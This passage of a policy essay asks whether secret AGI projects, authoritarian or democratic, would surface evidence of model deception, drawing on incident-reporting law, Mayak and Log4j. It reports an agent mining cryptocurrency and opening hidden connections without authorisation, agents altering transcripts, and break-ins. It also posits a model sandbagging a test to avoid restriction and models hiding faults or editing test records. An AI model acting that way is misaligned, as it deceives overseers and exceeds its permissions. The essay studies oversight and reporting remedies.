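California's definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

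Nobody died or was injured in the break-ins of 2026. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the OpenAI agents' altered transcripts count as deception of the developer, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The most informative disclosures of the year were therefore probably voluntary. The public may learn little even from a report that the law requires, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

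The European code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category better than anything in California's list. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025. The Act itself only requires developers to report "without undue delay". Separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

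Illinois also enacted a law in July 2026 that will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law takes effect in January 2027. Because the audits are required by law, an auditor has less to fear from offending the company than METR does, though the company may still be paying the auditor.

Whistleblower protection is uneven. California forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so other employees have to rely on general labour law. New York's act has no whistleblower clause. In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These rules matter because companies have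 tried to silence staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the condition within days of Vox reporting it.

### Where a Chinese report goes first

China's 2021 rules on software flaws require a company to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. People who find flaws normally may not publish them before a fix exists, and may not share unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations.

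The best-known case came within three months of the rules taking effect. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud company, privately warned the Apache Software Foundation of a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a line of text. Apache's volunteers prepared a fix, and the flaw became public on 9 December. The ministry said it learned of the flaw that day from other organisations. On 22 December Chinese newspapers reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months for failing to tell it about the flaw promptly.

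Chen had done the right thing by international custom, because only Apache could repair the code. The two-day reporting duty did not clearly apply to Alibaba, since Log4j was not its product and the rules only encourage others to report. But the company had fallen short as the ministry's partner. It said its staff had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, and promised to comply better.

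The American government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in July 2022 that it had no evidence that China had exploited the flaw before it became public. But if Alibaba had told the ministry first, Chinese officials would have had up to two weeks' notice of a flaw affecting computers all over the world. The lesson for other Chinese companies was that telling the state late has worse consequences for them than telling a foreign maintainer late.

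The network incident rules of November 2025 have a similar effect. They require the operator of an affected network to report a breach above a certain size, such as a leak of more than a million people's data, to the authorities within hours. If a model broke into a Chinese company, the company would have to report it, but a laboratory whose model misbehaved harmlessly in a sandbox would not have to report anything under either set of rules. China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, but this mainly covers material such as political content, fraud or pornography. Like Beijing's direct air monitors, these rules make it harder to conceal a problem from superiors, and the public still depends on what officials choose to release.

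### What Chinese institutions and laboratories publish

China's guidance on severe risks from AI is mostly voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed an industry alliance's safety commitments, promising to test their models and be more open about safety. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A government-backed governance framework of September 2025 also lists loss of human control among the risks. American companies' frameworks were voluntary too until California's law required large developers to publish theirs.

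The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to UK AISI. It links existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest (2025) found that it mainly served to represent China abroad. At that point it had no record comparable to UK AISI's of testing unreleased models.

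Chinese laboratories have published some unflattering evidence. At the end of 2025, a team linked to Alibaba posted a technical report describing an agent called ROME. During training, the agent used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, though nobody had instructed it to do either. The team learned of this from alarms on Alibaba's cloud firewall, after its own training measurements had shown nothing wrong. The incident took up a short passage in a long paper about training methods and drew wide attention only the following March. Still, a Chinese company had voluntarily published an account of dangerous model behaviour, seven months before OpenAI published its own.

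Other disclosures have been more routine. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* on its R1 model, with safety tests in the supplement. In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The Shanghai laboratory tested Chinese and American models for severe risks in 2025 and reported that none had crossed its red lines.

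Comparisons depend on the companies chosen. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded eight developers on safety, with disclosure among its criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received grades in the C range, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received Ds, as did Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The group favours strict regulation, and its grades partly reward companies for writing the kind of document it likes. But the biggest difference is in access. All four companies that let METR examine their internal models for its Frontier Risk Report are American.

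Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which the leading American laboratories mostly do not, so anyone with enough computers can test the models. In September 2025 an American government centre ran DeepSeek's models and found that agents built on the latest version of R1 were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The centre did not need DeepSeek's permission, just as Edward Martell did not need the plant's permission to sample the soil near Rocky Flats. However, published weights do not show what happened during training or inside the laboratory, and Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights.

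## Would an authoritarian AGI project surface such evidence or bury it?

As far as outsiders know, no authoritarian state runs a single secret AGI project. *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a hypothetical one. In it, the Chinese company Z.ai builds a model so good at hacking that the security services block its release. The public gets a weakened version while the government keeps the full one, and the researchers who work on it hand over their passports. Four of the newsletter's staff put the chance of something like this at between 10 and 45 per cent.

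Suppose an engineer on such a project finds evidence that the model has deceived its testers. The model did badly on a hacking test, and it wrote in one line of its reasoning that a high score might lead the staff to restrict it. It has harmed nobody, and the line might mean very little.

### Six pressures on one engineer

Production targets made Mayak's managers reluctant to stop work for a fault. An AGI project would have targets too, so the engineer's manager would be pleased to learn that the model can do better than its score. The manager would probably order more training to raise the score, without addressing the deception. That training might make matters worse, because penalising a model for visible scheming can teach it to leave the scheming out of its reasoning. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) similarly warns that hasty repairs can reinforce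 the behaviour they are meant to remove.

As in 1957, personal blame would fall first on the people nearest the fault, so the engineer can expect the search for a culprit to begin with the team that trained the model. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. Officials who heard him know that he would want to be told about a deceptive model, but also that a team with such a model has failed at something he demanded in public. The speech raises the penalties for both hiding the model's deception and reporting it, so it may hardly change what the engineer does.

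Compartments would keep her from knowing what the log means. Suppose that harmless glitches produce, on average, one suspicious transcript a month for every two teams. A team that sees one has little reason for alarm, since about 40 per cent of teams would see at least one by chance in a given month. But if ten teams each see one in the same month, that makes ten where five would be expected, and chance would produce ten or more only about 3 per cent of the time. Someone who could read all ten logs would order an investigation, but each team, seeing only its own, would reasonably do nothing.

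The deception in the test has no victim who could complain. If the model had broken into a company's computers, a foreign company could publish what happened, while a Chinese one would probably tell the authorities and keep quiet. Like the skilled staff of Mayak's closed city, leading AI researchers have some leverage. ChinaTalk's staff describe them as a small, close circle, many with experience abroad, whom a state project could hardly do without. One of them could perhaps insist on an investigation and keep their job.

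Concern for prestige mainly affects what the public hears. Sputnik went into orbit five days after the tank exploded, and the Soviet state had good reason to keep the world's attention on the launch. But prestige can also affect reports inside a project. Once a leader has praised a model, a report that it deceives its developers would embarrass him, so a manager will hesitate to send it.

Fear of helping a rival gives everyone a respectable reason for silence, because a foreign spy could use a report on how a model fooled its testers to judge how capable the model is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, in a balance of threats they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that expects sabotage will classify its project's failures along with its progress. The same fear could also help the engineer get a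 response. If she suggested that a foreign power had tampered with the training data, the security service would probably act at once, though it might look for a spy instead of examining the model.

### Would the leaders hear?

The project's leaders would probably hear within days if the model broke into outside systems, because alarms would go off on other people's computers and too many people would know. Evidence that appears only as a line in a log is much easier to lose. If the engineer's report went up at all, it would pass through managers who could honestly call the result a quirk of the test, and it might reach the top as a note that testing needed improvement.

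The leaders could also look for themselves. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, points out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. But an official would have to know which of millions of transcripts to open and what to look for. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin reports hearing at the Shanghai conference that regulators care mainly about whether AI's answers follow the state's content rules, and that loss of control is barely a priority for the laboratories, though some safety institutes pay it more attention.

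The leaders also depend on advisers to explain what a finding means. A ChinaTalk writer worries that everyone with the technical knowledge to brief the Chinese government also has a stake in the AI race. Stalin had the same problem, because Kurchatov, who could explain the reactor to him, also needed it to run.

### Would other teams hear?

If the leaders took the deception seriously, they might order every laboratory to keep models away from their own test records. They probably wouldn't tell other teams the reason for the new rule. Soviet reactor operators likewise received the rule about control rods without an explanation.

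China's commercial laboratories are better placed to surface such evidence today, because they publish papers and model weights and their researchers know one another. A state project would cut many of these ties. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models, although laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights.

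### Would the public and foreign governments hear?

The public would almost certainly hear nothing from a secret project unless something forced the state to speak. An Alibaba team published a report that its agent had mined cryptocurrency without authorisation, but Alibaba wanted credit for its research, and a secret project would have no such reason to publish.

Foreign governments might well learn more than the country's own citizens, as the CIA did about Mayak. They could learn from spies, emigrants, or the victims of a model that attacked computers abroad. The project's leaders would seldom tell them voluntarily, but a leader who feared losing control of AI would have a good selfish reason to let rivals know that his engineers were having trouble. A project that hides its failures looks more advanced than it is, so its rivals may hurry and take more risks. In the late 1950s, the United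 States rushed to build long-range missiles when American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds, but by 1961 analysts could find only four.

### The case that authoritarian states hide disasters

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. They think officials who fear losing their jobs hold back bad news until a small failure becomes a large one. In the 1990s, local Chinese officials suppressed reports that people were catching HIV by selling blood or receiving transfusions. Drexel and Kelley write that at least a million people were infected, and that many of the officials were promoted even after the facts came out.

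Drexel and Kelley also argue that the state erases disasters from public memory, so nobody can press for change. They call this "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried wreckage at the site. They link this amnesia to the Chinese public's optimism about technology. In a 2022 survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely reach the public.

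Their account of officials agrees with the evidence from J. Prefecture and Wuhan. The argument from public memory is weaker. China's high-speed rail network has grown several times over since the 2011 collision without another on that scale, and its airlines and dams also became safer under censorship. Engineers can remember a disaster even when newspapers are forbidden to mention it. A survey of the public also reveals little about how a specialist would treat an alarming log.

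Drexel and Kelley expected critics to reply that China regulates AI more than America does and lags behind in the most dangerous systems. They answered that much of the regulation protects the party, and that Chinese firms are good at copying and adapting other people's models. The break-ins that came to light in the summer of 2026 all involved American companies' models. This does not refute Drexel and Kelley, because it could be that American models are stronger, that American companies admit more, or both. They had also written that America's lead exposed it to damaging failures.

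### Would a controlling regime hunt for a disobedient machine?

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, draws the opposite conclusion from the party's character. In CNBC (2024), he argued that the Chinese government would have reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control. He said Elon Musk had told him about a meeting in early 2023 at which Musk warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence would control China instead of the Communist Party. Some of them had apparently never considered this. Less than a month later, Tegmark said, China issued its first AI regulations.

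The story is weak evidence, because China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, before Musk visited Beijing at the end of May. Tangermann reported Musk's own, milder version, in which the warning "did resonate".

Better evidence comes from Chinese specialists. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over two years in how China's AI community discussed safety. In a 2026 discussion that Pekingnology transcribed, the scientist Zeng Yi said that nobody yet had scientific evidence or a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. A researcher at a state think tank, writing in Huanqiu (2026), proposed that, to avoid an AI "Chernobyl moment", the makers of powerful models publish safety reports, submit to outside checks and log what their models do. But he thought the world worried too much about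 AI autonomy and too little about people misusing AI.

So the rulers may well want to know about a disobedient model, but this helps only if their inspectors can recognise one. The inspectors have mainly dealt with models that produce forbidden political content. A model that gives perfect answers about the party while editing its own test records would pass the checks they know best. Remler, who works at the think tank where Drexel and Kelley worked, describes Chinese AI governance as an instrument of political control, not of safety in the Western sense. That may be too sweeping after Xi's speech. Paul Triolo, who was also in Shanghai, thought the speech groundbreaking and saw a growing network of Chinese institutes able to test advanced models.

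A frightened ruler could also have the engineers train the model until it stops showing disobedience. That would reassure the ruler whether or not the model had become more obedient.

### Does the type of regime matter much?

Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that neither democracies nor the strictest authoritarian states can hold autonomous AI to account. Law works by threatening people and companies with sanctions, and an AI system is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. That is a fair point about the machines, but an engineer's manager can still be punished or rewarded, so his argument leaves open whether anyone would report what the machine did.

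The argument is stronger if it rests on institutions rather than on the type of regime alone. The United States, a democracy, kept Hanford's secrets for decades, while China made flying safer with a separate regulator and data that pilots could not alter. An authoritarian AGI project with a separate inspector and good records might surface more evidence of danger than a democratic one with neither. The type of regime still matters because it limits which institutions can exist. China could copy American aviation rules, but it could not have copied the Freedom of Information Act without changing how it is governed.

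Policy can also change greatly within one regime. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing has shifted between control and growth depending on how strong it believes its economy and technology are. If it tightens control when it feels secure and loosens it when it feels behind, a warning about a model would meet the most resistance when the project was hurrying to catch up. American policy may be similarly changeable, since the government's approach to AI changed sharply between 2023 and 2026.

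### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy in any country

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worries mainly about the United States in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that companies already have new abilities for three to nine months before the public hears of them, and he expects leaders to keep AGI secret for longer. A few dozen people would then judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously.

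Kokotajlo expects the company to bring the president in early. If it did not, a whistleblower might persuade the White House to shut the project down. A president who already shared the secret would be more likely to think "Traitor!" The president could not judge the safety evidence himself, and any outside expert he consulted might leak the secret. So a secret American project could put its engineer in much the same position as an engineer on a Chinese project.

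Invented figures can illustrate how far the two cases could converge. Suppose each person who knows of a danger has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it in a given year in a free country, and a 0.1 per cent chance in a repressive one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks out is as follows.

| People who know | Free country | Repressive country |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
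| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

On these figures, a secret shared by 30 people in a free country is as safe as one shared by 300 in a repressive country. A democratic government could lose much of its advantage in surfacing evidence by keeping the project small. AI makes this easier, because a project that automates its research needs fewer people.

Kokotajlo's best argument is about error more than concealment. Only a few specialists calculated that tank 14 was safe without cooling, and nobody outside could check their work. He wants companies to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally. He also wants them to publish their argument that each model is safe, and to let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. He thinks this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower on the problem.

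One objection to openness is that it helps rivals. Kokotajlo once believed this, but he now thinks that rivals are racing anyway and will learn most of what is kept secret by spying, just as Stalin knew more about the American bomb project than Congress did. This reply is convincing for safety arguments and test results, which would not help a rival much. It is less convincing for details of training methods, and Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's key evidence in November 2026 to keep such details from rivals. Kokotajlo also accepts that terrorists must not get the model weights. His remedies depend on companies that keep promises and employees who can criticise them safely, so they would do more for an American project than for an authoritarian one.

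### Where the comparison with Mayak breaks down

At Mayak the harm fell on soldiers, prisoners and villagers, while the men who ran the programme could live on in comfort. A loss of control over AGI could harm the rulers themselves, which gives them a much stronger motive to learn of danger than Khrushchev had to learn about a waste tank. The engineer's motive to report danger is weaker, because he would suffer for an unwelcome report now, while the catastrophe is uncertain and everyone would share it. Rulers may also fail to act even when they are in danger themselves, as Marshal Nedelin did when he stayed near a rocket whose launch he had hurried and was killed when it exploded.

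Digital records are easier to smuggle out than the physical evidence at Mayak, and easier to destroy. An engineer could carry out thousands of transcripts on a memory card, but an administrator could delete them all in a minute, while strontium stayed in the soil around Mayak. The engineer can also repeat her test a thousand times, and so can anyone who doubts her, if they have the same version of the model, whereas the managers at Mayak could not safely repeat an explosion to convince Moscow.

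Swedish monitors detected Chernobyl's fallout two days after the explosion, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. A model that deceives a tester releases nothing that monitors abroad could detect. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that algorithms, unlike missiles, can't be counted, and that it is hard to discover everything one can do. ChinaTalk's staff add that satellites can find a data centre but can't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used, so a state could hide a secret model among ordinary ones. Foreigners would detect a model that attacked their computers, but they might not know for years that a project had watched its model deceive testers.

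The largest difference is that an AI system might hide its own faults, which the waste in tank 14 could not do. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that models able to recognise a test may underperform on purpose or conceal their aims. Kokotajlo distinguishes faults that lead a system to hide them from faults that do not, and thinks that one fault of the first kind could be catastrophic once the system has enough ability and access. Even an honest project might have no evidence of such a fault to report.

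Leaders might try to bypass their managers by having an AI system read every log and report directly to them. Warnings would no longer get lost as they passed through managers, but the leaders would be relying on one model's account of another. If the monitoring system's developers had also trained it to please officials, its reports might match what the leaders already heard from their managers.

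### Remedies for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and proposed seven safety features for an AGI project under direct American government control. Several of them could also work in other countries.

Her reporting rules would take some decisions away from nervous managers. Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever they scaled up a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Effective computing power counts improvements in method as well as extra chips. A separate emergency channel would copy CRITIC, an American intelligence system that sends urgent cables to the president and other officials at once. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

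Staff who disagreed with their superiors would have a channel modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the complaint and must try to settle it. A surrogate can argue the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous, and the dissenter can appeal.

She would also let any member of the technical staff briefly pause a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. One designated person would carry out the pause and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause.

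A board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress, would vote by supermajority on whether each model could pass to the next stage. Internal auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules. A different team would estimate the risk, separately from the people making the decisions, because people who want to go ahead tend to estimate the risk as low. At Mayak, the same ministry set the production targets and investigated the explosion.

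An authoritarian government could adopt the parts of this plan that serve the people at the top. China already rewards prompt reports of network incidents. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* describes lenient treatment or exemption for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported in time, and DLA Piper (2025) notes heavier penalties for concealment that causes serious harm. The state also runs a hotline and a website for reporting incidents, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*. In the earlier example, an official would report a fault only if the chance of discovery was above one in three. If leniency cut the penalty for reporting from 10 to 2, and the penalty for hiding rose from 30 to 40, the threshold would fall to one in 20. The state would have more difficulty making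 the engineer's manager forgive her for reporting.

| Remedy | Could an authoritarian state adopt it without loosening its rule? |
|---|---|
| Logs copied automatically to a separate office | Yes, and it would strengthen the leaders' control |
| Fixed reporting triggers and an emergency channel | Yes |
| Leniency for prompt reports | Yes; China has it for network incidents |
| Inspectors separate from the developer | Yes, if both answer to the leaders |
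| Any engineer may pause training | On paper, but using the power could look like sabotage |
| Anonymous dissent before an independent panel | Partly; the security service could probably identify the dissenter |
| A board that can overrule the leaders | No |
| Published safety arguments and outside critics | Only within limits that the state could change at any time |
| Foreign checks on computing power | Possibly, if rivals accept the same |

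Automatic logging is the most promising of these, for the same reason that direct air monitors worked. To be useful, a copy of the logs has to leave the laboratory before the staff or the model can alter it. The people who read it must not depend on the laboratory's managers for their jobs, and they need enough skill to recognise a deception that the developers missed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has much of that skill, but it develops advanced models itself, and Triolo found little public evidence that it had a legal right to test other companies' models before release.

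Some foreign verification is possible without political reform. The Soviet Union accepted satellite monitoring of its missiles in 1972, under Brezhnev. It accepted regular inspections inside its missile bases only in a 1987 treaty, after Gorbachev had begun to loosen censorship. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests monitoring energy use and building controls into AI chips, and thinks countries could develop such tools together because the tools are less sensitive than the models. These tools could detect that a project was training a larger model than it had agreed to, but they would not detect deception, because a model uses no more electricity when it lies to its testers.

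Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for testing AI, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Speakers there also proposed a common vocabulary for AI incidents and agreed thresholds for reporting them. They cited the 1972 agreement on how American and Soviet naval ships should behave when they met as a precedent. That agreement worked even though the two governments did not trust each other, partly because each could see the other's ships. An agreement to report incidents that nobody else could see would need more trust, and people in Shanghai doubted that the United States would keep its promises.

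### What would count as evidence?

We could not infer from a secret project's silence whether it was safe, because a project hiding problems would be silent too. The observations below would be more informative.

| Position | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian states bury such evidence (Drexel and Kelley) | Leaked records reveal a serious model failure that managers kept from the country's leaders | A Chinese state laboratory publishes a serious failure before any foreigner has found it |
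| Rulers who want control will look for disobedient models (Tegmark) | Chinese rules start to require reports of deception in tests, and regulators hold back a leading model because of it | Regulators approve a model for its political answers, and outsiders then catch it deceiving testers |
| Institutions matter more than the type of regime | Chinese developers report more failures after inspectors gain legal access to their models | Such access changes nothing, or only reports to the state increase |
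| Secrecy is unsafe in any country (Kokotajlo) | A secret Western project overlooks or hides a failure that its own staff later reveal | Opened files from a secret project show that a small team caught and fixed serious deception |

Some of this evidence could arrive soon. China publishes its rules, so anyone can see whether companies are required to report deception during testing. Outsiders can also keep testing Chinese models whose weights are public. Leaked or opened files may take decades, and by then the models they describe will be out of use. The most informative single event would be a serious failure in a Chinese laboratory that a foreign victim discovered independently. Investigators could then compare when the victim noticed with when the laboratory, the ministry and the leaders first knew.
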